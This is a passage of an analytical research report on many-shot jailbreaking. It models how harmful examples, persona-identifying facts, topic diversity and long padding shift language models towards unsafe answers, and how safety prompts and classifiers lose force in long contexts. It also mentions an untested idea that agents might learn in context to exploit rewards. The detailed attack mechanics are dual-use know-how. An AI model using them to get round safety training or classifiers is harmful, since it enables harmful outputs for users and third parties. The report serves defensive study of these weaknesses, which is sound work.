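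The remaining explanation is that each further example counts for less partly because of averaging. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked this out for repeated attempts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. Yet the negative logarithm of the success rate averaged over many problems often falls as a power law in $k$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that it follows a power law with exponent $b$ when the density of problems with success probability $p$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$ near zero. After the easy problems are solved, a few very hard ones dominate the average.

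The data support this explanation. On 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the curve for each item was exponential. Llama 3 8B was the exception, as its average fell faster than a power law. This fits the explanation, because every harmful request succeeded against it at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard requests.

Examples in one prompt are not independent attempts, but the same arithmetic of averaging applies. Suppose all questions start at log-odds of −5, and each example adds 1 nat for half of them and 0.1 nats for the other half. The log-odds of the averaged probability rise from −5 to about 0 over the first ten examples, but by only 0.07 over the next ten. An experimenter who saw only the average would conclude that later examples count for much less, although for any given question each example adds the same amount.

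Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 prompts with randomly chosen questions, and they note that it fits averages better than raw data. Averaging therefore probably accounts for some of their $t$. I would be surprised if it accounted for all of it, because Joo and Klabjan found a loss of efficiency in settings built to isolate the learning itself.

The cause of this diminishing effect matters to developers. If it comes from redundancy or weak inference, each request takes many examples to flip. If it comes from averaging, some requests flip early and others hardly at all, so the average crossover length overstates the safety of those that flip earliest. Plotting each request separately, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for repeated attempts, would help distinguish these cases.

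### Whether models are Bayesian at all

This assumes that a model's updates at least resemble Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that they don't. To test the martingale property, they gave models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of observations, let each model continue the series, and checked whether its average forecast drifted.

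Given 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left that range more often over 100 further flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly from Bayesian behavior. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as the data grew. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

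Gupta and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from similar evidence: they think the models' updating is broadly sound. In their tests, models began with a bias towards heads, and base models largely ignored a sentence stating the coin's true bias. Actual flips changed their forecasts much more. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, but some error remained even after 100, which they blame mostly on bad starting assumptions.

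The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Falck and colleagues test for exact coherence on data whose order carries no information. Gupta and colleagues test whether forecasts are roughly Bayesian, allowing an extra constant for forgetting. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change would also give old flips less weight, and would fail a test that assumes order is irrelevant. Order usually matters in ordinary text, so it would make sense for a model trained on it to discount older evidence too.

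The drift in long continuations is also less relevant to many-shot prompts than the slow fall in uncertainty. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step accumulates as the model generates text. In a many-shot prompt, the adversary writes all the examples, so the model's own errors don't accumulate in the same way. The slow fall in uncertainty is more relevant because it suggests that some models extract less from each example than they could.

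More recent tests show errors in the opposite direction. Samanta and colleagues gave seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' forecasts were often closer to 0% or 100% than the evidence supported. The small models could also give visibly different forecasts when they received the same flips in a single prompt. If larger models also overreact to examples of bad behaviour, their crossover lengths will be shorter than an ideal reader's, however much they discount later examples.

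Arora and colleagues sensibly say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. To predict crossover lengths, it would be enough for the log-odds to rise by a predictable amount per example and for that amount to carry over from one kind of prompt to another, even without strict coherence.

The second condition looks doubtful. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's judgements of a story's mood changed from sentence to sentence in *Stories in Space*. They found orderly paths through a small number of dimensions, but they write that evidence accumulation varies enormously with the text, which makes it hard to model directly. Values of $g$ and $t$ fitted to short yes-or-no questions about one trait may therefore not carry over to a prompt made of long, varied answers to harmful requests.

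## Which features of the context carry evidence

Two prompts with the same number of examples can shift a model by very different amounts. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues varied four features of the prompt: the number of examples, the share that are harmful, the number of categories of harm they cover, and how heavily the experimenters altered the images or wording to provoke a harmful answer. They attacked seven models that read both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful.

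Their theory is the two-mode mixture. A cluster test on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states supports it. Two clusters fit the data clearly better than any other number tested, scoring 96,813 compared with 100,323 for three clusters, the next best (lower is better).

### The number of examples

More examples raised the success rate in every model. These are the percentages of prohibited requests that received a prohibited answer:

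| Harmful examples | Qwen3-VL-8B, images | GPT-5.4, text | Gemini 3.5 Flash, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| 12 | 65.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

For the image attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, the log-odds of success rise by 0.25 nats per example over the first four examples and by only 0.08 per example over the next eight. They would rise in a straight line if every example added the same evidence and success simply tracked the unwanted mode. A discount exponent $t$ of about 0.55 would give roughly the observed slowdown.

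In all 21 combinations of model and attack type, the first four examples raised the log-odds more than the middle four did. But in ten of the 21, the last four also raised them more than the middle four, which would not happen if each additional example counted for steadily less. Noise could explain some of these cases, since the rates typically vary by one to three points between runs.

The success rate also depends on how often each mode answers the requests, which nobody has measured, so it doesn't equal the probability of the unwanted mode. If the unwanted mode answered 68% of the requests and the wanted mode answered none, the Qwen3-VL-8B figures would mean that the unwanted mode's log-odds rose by 0.36 nats per example over the first four examples, 0.19 over the next four and 0.34 over the last four. Under that assumption, the same data show almost no overall decline in the rise per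 example.

The first row of the table isn't a clean baseline either, so its 26.3% can't be used to calculate the starting gap. Zhang and colleagues altered the final request in the same way as the examples, so the model was under attack even with no examples in its prompt.

They also tested whether the features' effects on the log-odds add up. Their logistic curve assumes that each extra example, each step in harmful share, each step in strength and each extra category adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. They fitted it to part of their measurements and predicted the rest with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. This test is not precise enough to detect the slowdown, because even a straight line in log-odds through the four Qwen3-VL-8B rates above misses them by only two to seven points.

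### Benign examples and stronger examples

Benign examples work as counter-evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 49.2% of the requests with four harmful image examples in the context, and 40.8% with four harmful and four benign ones. As a rough estimate, each benign example lowered the log-odds of answering by 0.08 nats, a third of what each harmful example had added. This fits the earlier argument that good behaviour is weak evidence against a mode that often produces good behaviour too.

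At this exchange rate, a prompt should have no net effect when a quarter of its examples are harmful. That is close to what happened. In all seven models, two harmful image examples among eight gave a success rate within two points of the rate with no examples at all. (Zhang and colleagues built a defence on this, which inserts benign examples into prompts that look risky.)

However, these numbers need replication. For each of the seven models, the paper reports the same standard deviation, to two decimal places, in both of the conditions just compared. Separate sets of runs would almost never produce such a match. The mistake may be confined to the standard deviations, but it's a reason not to rely much on small differences between the tables.

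Zhang and colleagues come closest to varying the evidence in each example, with the number of examples fixed, when they vary how strongly each image is altered. Eight image examples altered half as strongly as usual brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 49.1%, almost exactly the same as four examples at the usual strength. This looks like the trade-off the theory predicts, in which twice the evidence per example halves the number required. The match is less close for GPT-5.4, where eight weaker examples gave 39.9% and four at the usual strength gave 33.6%.

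It doesn't really test the divergence $D$, though, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much likelier the altered example was under one mode than the other. Strength here is the size of an alteration to an image or a piece of text. The test requests were also altered, and stronger alterations could have made them more effective regardless of what the examples contributed.

### Diversity and redundancy

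GPT-5.4 answered 31.0% of the requests with eight image examples from a single category of harm, and 46.1% with eight examples spread over eight categories. In five of the seven models, eight examples from one category had less effect than four examples drawn from the usual mix of four categories, so for these models the number of examples alone does not predict which set works better.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by redundancy. They subtract a penalty for every pair of harmful examples:

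$$L = L_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i - \sum_j \beta_j - \sum_{i<k} \gamma_{ik}$$

The first three terms are the usual sum of starting log-odds, evidence and counter-evidence. The penalty $\gamma_{ik}$ is larger when harmful examples $i$ and $k$ resemble each other.

The idea is sensible, but the formula predicts poorly if the penalty is the same for every pair. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so each new example would help the adversary less than the one before by a fixed amount, and eventually new examples would lower the success rate. A constant penalty fitted to the first eight image examples on Qwen3-VL-8B predicts that the success rate would fall to about 50% with twelve, but the measured rate was 65%. The penalties must therefore get smaller as the prompt grows, and the theory doesn't specify how.

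Redundancy may be only part of the explanation. The test requests cover many categories, so examples from a single category are off-topic for most of them. Adding categories reduces repetition, but it also makes it more likely that the prompt contains something close to the final request.

### Topics that the examples leave out

Anil and colleagues separated these two effects by asking Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after examples that contained no deception. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with examples of deception.

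The result for deception is the most favourable. In most of the other categories, leaving out the topic weakened the attack, although its success still rose with the number of examples. Varied examples can therefore at least partly make up for a missing topic. This matters because an adversary may be asking for something because no examples of it are available.

A mixture of exactly two modes, one that refuses and one that complies, can't explain why the narrow examples failed. With only those two, a long run of compliance with requests for discriminatory content would identify the complying mode, and the model would then comply with requests for deception too. The model must be able to represent something in between, such as an assistant that makes an exception for one topic.

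Adding that possibility changes the count considerably. Suppose the broad unwanted mode has a prior weight of one in a million, and an exception for any single topic has a weight of one in a thousand, independent of exceptions for other topics. Suppose also that the prompt contains enough examples on each topic to rule out an assistant that always refuses requests about it.

| Topics in the examples | Weight of separate exceptions | Weight of the broad mode | Chance of complying on a new topic |
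|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | about 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | about 50% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 99.9% |

Adding a thousand examples on the first topic would not change the top row, because a narrow exception for that topic explains them as well as the broad mode does. But each new topic multiplies the odds in favour of the broad mode by a thousand, because the broad mode accounts for every topic with one unlikely assumption, while narrow exceptions need another for each topic. If all the examples are on one topic, the crossover length for a different topic may be infinite.

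The weights are invented, and real exceptions are surely not independent. A model that makes one exception is probably more likely to make another, which would make the jump between the rows less sharp. Anil and colleagues saw a gradual rise in most categories, which also suggests that the real change is less abrupt than the one shown here.

### Harmless facts that identify a character

The same reasoning implies that harmless examples can bring out a harmful mode if they point to a harmful character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in an experiment posted on a forum in 2026. They filled the prompt with short questions and first-person answers, each giving a harmless fact about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace or his taste in music. Then they asked Llama 3.3 70B five questions about its identity and five open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of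 the world. They put each question in a separate conversation and repeated it 20 times.

The model identified itself as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after 15. As this happened, a judge model's alignment score for its answers to the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues fits the identity curve well.

How much evidence a fact carries does not depend on whether it is harmless. An AI assistant would normally answer that it has no birthplace, so even the first fact, a birthplace, is strong evidence that the speaker is not the assistant. Later facts mostly rule out other people. Once the model is continuing as one particular man, it can draw on everything it learned about him, including his views on subjects that were not in the prompt.

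The prompt would also fit a narrower explanation, an assistant that gives these particular answers and is otherwise normal. Berczi and colleagues argue that the model adopts a broad persona instead because that persona accounts for many different facts at once, which they call a Bayesian Occam's razor effect. They use the same idea to explain why the method failed, even with 90 examples, on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, which don't belong to any well-known character. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the failures and did not measure how familiar each character was to the model.

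Susceptibility depended on both the model and the character. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, and its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80 even with 32 facts. But after a single example, it answered like the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film about 44% of the time, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. A crossover length measured for one persona is therefore weak evidence about the length for another persona in the same model.

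There are two reasons not to equate this with a jailbreak. First, the alignment drop depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. Second, the model may be playing the part the prompt seems to call for. Berczi and colleagues report that some replies show awareness of the imitation and others do not. The researchers did not ask for dangerous help, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the persona would provide it.

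In one experiment, the prompt mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, with a pair of tags around the Hitler facts only. When the final question also had the tags, the model answered as Hitler nearly every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the ordinary assistant. Tagging the ordinary answers instead reversed the effect. A single running total of evidence for and against the Hitler persona can't describe this, because the same examples lead to different modes depending on whether the final question has tags.

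One version of GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned to adopt a Hitler persona only when certain tags appeared. Ordinary assistant answers with those tags in the context reduced how often it identified as Hitler on tagged questions from 60% to zero, but the same kind of answers without tags raised the rate to 72%. Benign examples can thus fail to reduce an unwanted behaviour, or even increase it, if they don't share the format that triggers it.

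Internal measurements also show a persona strengthening gradually. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a growing list of statements by a psychopathic speaker. The weight of that persona in the model's internal state, relative to a few others, rose from 0.33 to 0.95. The 0.33 is not the prior weight $w$, because the method divides the total among only the chosen personas. The measurement comes from the layer where the personas were furthest apart, which favours a clear result.

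### Behaviour to continue and text to consult

Narrow bad advice can have a similarly broad effect. Researchers first saw this in fine-tuning and named it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code makes it praise dictators in answer to unrelated questions. Most of the effect disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the broad misalignment worse, which parallels the role of diversity in prompts. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of bad behaviour outside the training domain follows a predictable line when plotted against the rate inside it.

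Afonin and colleagues showed that examples in a prompt can shift a model into an unwanted mode without any training. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the context is responsible. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice, either as earlier questions and answers to continue or as documents to consult, with the advice worded identically in both formats. They tested ten sets of advice in each field on 64 questions.

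The question-and-answer version produced misaligned answers 30 percentage points more often than the document version for finance, and 32 points more often for sport. The document version had almost no effect, producing misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The gap remained after Liu and colleagues removed every question about money, danger, medicine or crime.

A reckless assistant is much more likely than a careful one to give reckless advice, so such advice in the assistant's own answers is evidence that it is reckless. Reckless advice in a document provides almost no evidence about the assistant, because someone else wrote it and a careful assistant could be given the same document. The likelihood ratio for the document is therefore close to one, and its logarithm is close to zero.

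Another of their tests fits that explanation less well. When Liu and colleagues told the model to continue in the style of the documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%, although the documents still had another author. The researchers acknowledge that plain instruction-following would produce the same pattern. Telling the model to continue harmless documents of the same length produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needs both bad content and a reason to imitate it.

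Grok 4.1 showed the effect, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not, and a range of open-weight models did not show it consistently, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight pieces of financial advice and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. But under the simple sum, more examples of the same kind should never help the wanted mode. One plausible explanation is that a long run of reckless advice makes the prompt easier to recognise as an attack, and that the two-mode model leaves out this evidence.

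### When the model writes part of the evidence

In a conversation, the model's own replies join the context and count as evidence about who is speaking. Small lapses don't necessarily lead to larger ones, because the reply to Nardo's conjecture applies here. If the model's replies are the only new text, an exact Bayesian mixture that gives the unwanted mode a 1% share at the start will settle into that mode in only about 1% of conversations.

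Systematic drift therefore needs another source, which may be the other speaker or a mismatch between how the model writes and how it reads. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied drift without an adversary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in a shared region and ended in a region characteristic of that model. The same happened when the two copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

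When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together, across 17 pairings, than those the same models reached when talking to themselves. Often one model moved more than the other. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do this more too.

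In this report's terms, the partner's text acts as evidence for another way of speaking, and models differ in how far it moves them. But Ko and Geiping measured style and meaning, not harm, and most of what spread was habits such as flattery. The models' opinions did not steadily become more extreme. The work they review includes more dramatic cases, such as Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to a nearly wordless exchange of symbols. Such drift shows that a model can leave its usual mode without anyone supplying examples, but not that it will end up in a dangerous one.

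For agents, the record of their own past actions could matter more. Anil and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees this record and the rewards its actions earned might learn in context to exploit the reward, overriding its safety training, but they did not test this.

Evidence is mixed on how much a model's own past replies influence its later ones. Liu and colleagues placed reckless advice in genuine earlier turns, so that it appeared to be the model's own. Without an instruction to continue in that style, no more than 4.8% of later answers were misaligned. With the instruction, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points, whether the advice appeared as its own replies or as a tool's output. Grok 4.1's rate reached 35% for finance when the advice appeared as its own, but stayed below 2% when the advice came from a tool.

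Zhang and colleagues spread their examples over several turns instead of putting them all in one message. With eight examples, this lowered the success rates on Qwen3-VL-8B by four to six points. They conclude that success depends on the accumulated evidence rather than its placement, which is roughly right for this model. However, they supplied the model's replies in every turn. An adversary in a live conversation has to work with whatever the model writes, and under the conversation theorem of Wolf and colleagues, every refusal increases the prompt length that is guaranteed to shift the model.

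## How long contexts weaken safety without adding evidence

Most many-shot experiments increase the number of examples and the length of the prompt together. If length weakens safety by itself, the evidence from the examples is not the only reason harmful answers become more common in long prompts. Developers would then also have to worry about long documents that contain no examples of bad behaviour.

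### Why length could matter

One explanation is that a long context dilutes the safety instruction. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the next. They add up to one in each attention head, so a safety instruction shares that total with everything else in the context. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an instruction of $s$ tokens loses influence as the context length $l$ grows, because it makes up only $s/l$ of the context.

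Attention does not follow that formula exactly. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured attention to the system prompt during conversations. It fell as the conversation went on, and the model drifted from its instructions at the same time. Within a single turn, however, it levelled off, whereas evenly spread attention would have kept falling. The paper hypothesizes that the loss of attention causes the drift, though their co-occurrence doesn't prove it, and suggests that countering the loss could reduce the drift.

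The other explanation is that most safety training uses short inputs, so very long prompts are unlike most of the training examples. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *When Refusals Fail* as a possible reason for the erratic behaviour they observed.

The explanations make different predictions, which are easier to see in an equation. Suppose a safety instruction lowers the log-odds of the unwanted mode by $S$ nats in a short prompt, and a set of adversarial examples raises them by $E$. Then

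$$L = b - S\,f(m_S) + E\,f(m_E) + h(T)$$

where $b$ is the starting log-odds, $m_S$ and $m_E$ are the distances from the instruction and the examples to the final request, and $T$ is the total length. Under dilution, $f$ falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, which weakens the adversary's examples as well as the developer's instruction. If short training is the problem, $h$ moves away from zero in long prompts. The simple evidence account sets $f$ to 1 and $h$ to 0 everywhere.

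An ideal Bayesian reader could also show dilution if the writer can switch modes between sentences, because old evidence about the mode goes out of date. If the chances of switching in each direction add up to 1 in 1,000 per sentence, 693 neutral sentences halve any earlier change in the unwanted mode's share. Fading influence is therefore evidence against the assumption that modes are fixed, but not against Bayesian updating in general.

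### Filling the window with other material

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. They filled the context windows of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens of various materials, then asked 50 harmful questions, all of which models had refused when asked plainly.

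| What they varied | Result | Can evidence explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples in the same length | Success followed length; the number mainly changed where a decline began | Yes, if longer examples carry more evidence |
| Topic of the examples | Little consistent difference | Partly |
| Harmful or harmless examples | Harmless ones worked as well or better, most clearly in Llama models | Only with further assumptions |
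| One example repeated throughout | Worked better than varied harmful examples in Llama models | No |
| Meaningless placeholder text | Worked as well as harmful examples or better in Llama models | No |

The density result is weaker evidence for an effect of length than it looks. Kim and colleagues compared sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, with about 1,024, 256 and 64 tokens per example, respectively. (Their table of statistics lists 1,024 examples for the largest set, not 2,048.) Arora and colleagues found that models learn more from longer examples. If evidence grows with the number of tokens, all three sets contain about the same amount, and attack success should depend on total length even if evidence is what drives it.

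The effect of topic is harder to explain, because Anil and colleagues found that varied topics made an attack much more effective. Kim and colleagues point out that their own examples came from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues' examples came from a model without safety training. They suggest that an attack may depend on harmful patterns the model has not seen before.

The last two rows are the hardest for the evidence account to explain. On that account, further copies of the same example should add almost no evidence, and meaningless text shouldn't favour either mode because it should be about equally improbable under both.

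However, all of these comparisons began with an instruction to play a role without safety rules. They show that a jailbreak can work better in a long prompt, but not that meaningless text alone can jailbreak a model. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction with harmful examples, models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to the maximum length.

Success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt gained more examples, and rose again near the limit. The jailbreak instruction may also explain this pattern. The added examples could weaken the instruction by pushing it further from the request, and a length effect could then produce the late rise. But distance in tokens can't fully explain the decline, because when essays replaced the examples, the peak came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in most models. The number of question-and-answer pairs therefore seems to affect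 when the decline starts.

Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B behaved much as the evidence account predicts. Harmful examples made it more vulnerable and harmless ones did not. Tuning made it less vulnerable to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta reported fine-tuning Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the tuned model may treat a long run of harmful answers as a sign of an attack. That would explain why harmless examples worked better than harmful ones, but not why harmless examples made the model more vulnerable in the first place.

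Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the primary factor. I think that is too strong, since their results at a given length varied with the filler and the model's training. Their sample is also small. With 50 questions, a measured success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and shuffling the examples five times does not reduce it.

### Neutral text and a safety instruction

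In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested dilution more cleanly by inserting up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between a safety instruction and a jailbreak attempt. The attempt stayed at the end of the prompt, so the padding changed only the prompt's total length and the instruction's distance from the attempt.

Without padding or any defence, 56% of these attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5-4B, the main test model. A system prompt about misuse cut that by 21 percentage points, and one summarising Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of its model's values, cut it by 43. This protection shrank as the padding grew, until the model did worse with a system prompt than without one at the same padding length.

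Dilution explains why a distant safety instruction loses its protective effect, but not why it ends up helping the attacker. According to the equation, the instruction should stop mattering as $f$ approaches zero, and the two models should behave alike. Lowet and Kurzeja had expected the instruction's advantage to shrink with distance, and they offer no separate reason for it to become a disadvantage.

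The model without a system prompt gives an estimate of $h$, the effect of length alone. It resisted these proportions of the attacks:

| Tokens of padding | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% |
| 8,192 | 52.5% |
| 16,384 | 50.6% |
| 32,768 | 45.9% |
| 65,536 | 35.9% |

A moderate amount of padding made this model slightly safer, but the longest padding raised the log-odds of a successful attack by 0.37 nats compared with no padding. In tests by Anil and colleagues, going from 16 to 32 deceptive examples, or about 5,400 more tokens, raised the log-odds of a harmful answer from Claude 2.0 by 1.3 nats. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differ, but it suggests that harmful examples weaken safety far more per token than neutral text does.

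We can't safely generalise from this one family of attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja left three other families out of the padding test because padding greatly changed their success even when the model had no defence. For those attacks, $h$ may be much larger.

Defences that act at every token held up at all lengths. These were refusal steering, which is a form of activation steering, and the adapters named in the paper's title. To make the adapters, Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on the constitution, and a matching set based on a handbook that covered careful work and had no ethical content. They trained a small add-on for the model on each set and subtracted the second from the first, to remove changes caused only by the documents' style. None of the training text contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

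Without the subtraction, an adapter trained only on the handbook documents made the model resist 36 to 44 percentage points fewer of the attacks used in the padding test. The subtracted adapters also did better than system prompts in conversations where an attacker adapts over several turns. But one such attack, which succeeded 99% of the time against the undefended model, still succeeded at least 65% of the time against the adapters that change the model's weights. The adapters also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests and lowered its scores on coding and tool use.

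Steering's robustness to padding doesn't favour dilution over the evidence account. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a constant shift in the log-odds, which neutral text would not change under either account. The system prompt's loss of influence is more informative, because if the modes are fixed, text that fits both equally well should not cancel earlier evidence.

### How other models respond to padding

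Neutral text alone does little to weaken safety in many recent models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) placed explicit harmful requests in unrelated book text as a control condition. Across 15 models, the average share of responses that did not fulfil the request was 100% with no book text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

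Some of that apparent safety may come from models overlooking the request, since a model that misses a harmful request also counts as safe. When Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b carried out 95% of them with no book text and 75% at 64,000 tokens.

Hadeliya and colleagues padded harmful tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens and found that refusal rates could rise or fall. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the main text. Neither dilution nor the evidence account predicts opposite changes from the same random padding. Differences in long-context training could produce them, but the experiment didn't measure training.

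A lower refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks also dropped sharply. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. A model that has lost track of its task may refuse or comply for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Different content at the same length

A prompt's content can affect safety even when its length stays the same. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 risky instructions, each paired with a related document, an unrelated document or random words of the same length. All four models were least safe with the related document. The effects of unrelated text and random words were similar.

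The same benchmark's headline result is that only two of 16 models, both Claude 3.5, behaved safely on more than 55% of its 1,543 long tasks. But a model passed a long task only if it gave two safe answers, one with the instruction before the document and one with it after, while a task with no document required only one. This stricter scoring could account for much of Gemini 1.5 Flash's fall from 77% without a document to 53% with one, since two independent answers at 77% would both be safe only 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 13%, which is too far for the scoring to explain.

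Lu and colleagues also varied document length, keeping the most relevant paragraphs in the shorter versions. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as documents grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that, so the drop in safety seems to come from the documents' content rather than their length. This doesn't fit the evidence account neatly, because a document that someone else wrote should be weak evidence about the assistant's character. The related text may instead make a harmful request look like routine work on a document.

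Content also mattered in a test of rules that safety training does not cover. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models followed eight formatting rules during a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule at any point in the conversation.

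A control in Gamage's study suggests that the failures depended largely on the content of the added text, although Gamage attributes them to diluted attention. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the context raised failure rates by 13 and 7 percentage points in the two models that received the control. Equally complex descriptions of simple monitoring tools had much less effect, although they were slightly longer. By Gamage's estimate, the content of the descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the increase.

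The evidence account may explain the difference between bans and requirements, though Gamage did not test this explanation. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to follow in its next reply. With the ban on bullet points, only replies that break it leave a visible example to imitate.

### Classifiers that miss the harmful part

Many products run a separate classifier that flags unsafe prompts and replies. These classifiers also get worse with length, and the evidence for dilution is much stronger here. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, embedded short passages, each labelled safe or unsafe, in neutral Wikipedia text. They tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of unsafe passages detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Accuracy on safe passages barely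 changed on average.

They then filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, so that the context grew without diluting the unsafe content. Detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. If the two effects add, dilution accounts for about two thirds of the original 51-point fall and length for the rest.

In six of the classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five when the passage was placed in the neutral text. Hiding everything else raised average detection from 48% to 70%. Keeping only an equal amount of random neutral text lowered detection to 24%, so shortening the input did not help by itself. Strengthening attention to the passage in a small set of attention heads raised detection by up to 6.4 percentage points, but doing so in randomly chosen heads did not help. These interventions are causal evidence that diluted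 attention makes classifiers miss unsafe text.

Dilution applies less directly to many-shot prompts, because harmful material fills most of the context, but the six classifiers' average detection rate for these prompts fell from 93% to 39% as the prompts grew sixteen times longer. One classifier did badly because in-context learning affected it too. Its output followed the format of the examples in the prompt, and 88% of its answers could not be read as verdicts.

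Splitting the input into pieces and checking each one raised average detection of many-shot prompts from 74% to 100%. That test set contained only attacks, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100%. On the main benchmark, which includes safe passages, the combined score for catching unsafe text and avoiding false alarms rose from 65 to 82 out of 100.

### Tests that separate the accounts

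Each term in the equation suggests a test. In all of them, the harmful request stays at the end of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Evidence, fixed modes | Dilution | Short safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text, with no instruction or examples | No change | No change | Safety changes at unfamiliar lengths |
| Add neutral text after a safety instruction | No change | The instruction's effect shrinks to zero | Safety changes, with or without the instruction |
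| Replace neutral text with harmful examples, at the same length | More harmful answers | More harmful answers | No change |
| Move the same examples further from the request, at the same length | No change | Fewer harmful answers | No change |

Researchers have run tests similar to the one in the top row by padding harmful requests or jailbreak attempts. The results vary by model, which neither the evidence account nor the dilution account easily explains. Lowet and Kurzeja ran the test that includes a safety instruction. The instruction's protective effect disappeared, as the dilution account predicts, and then reversed, which none of the accounts predicts.

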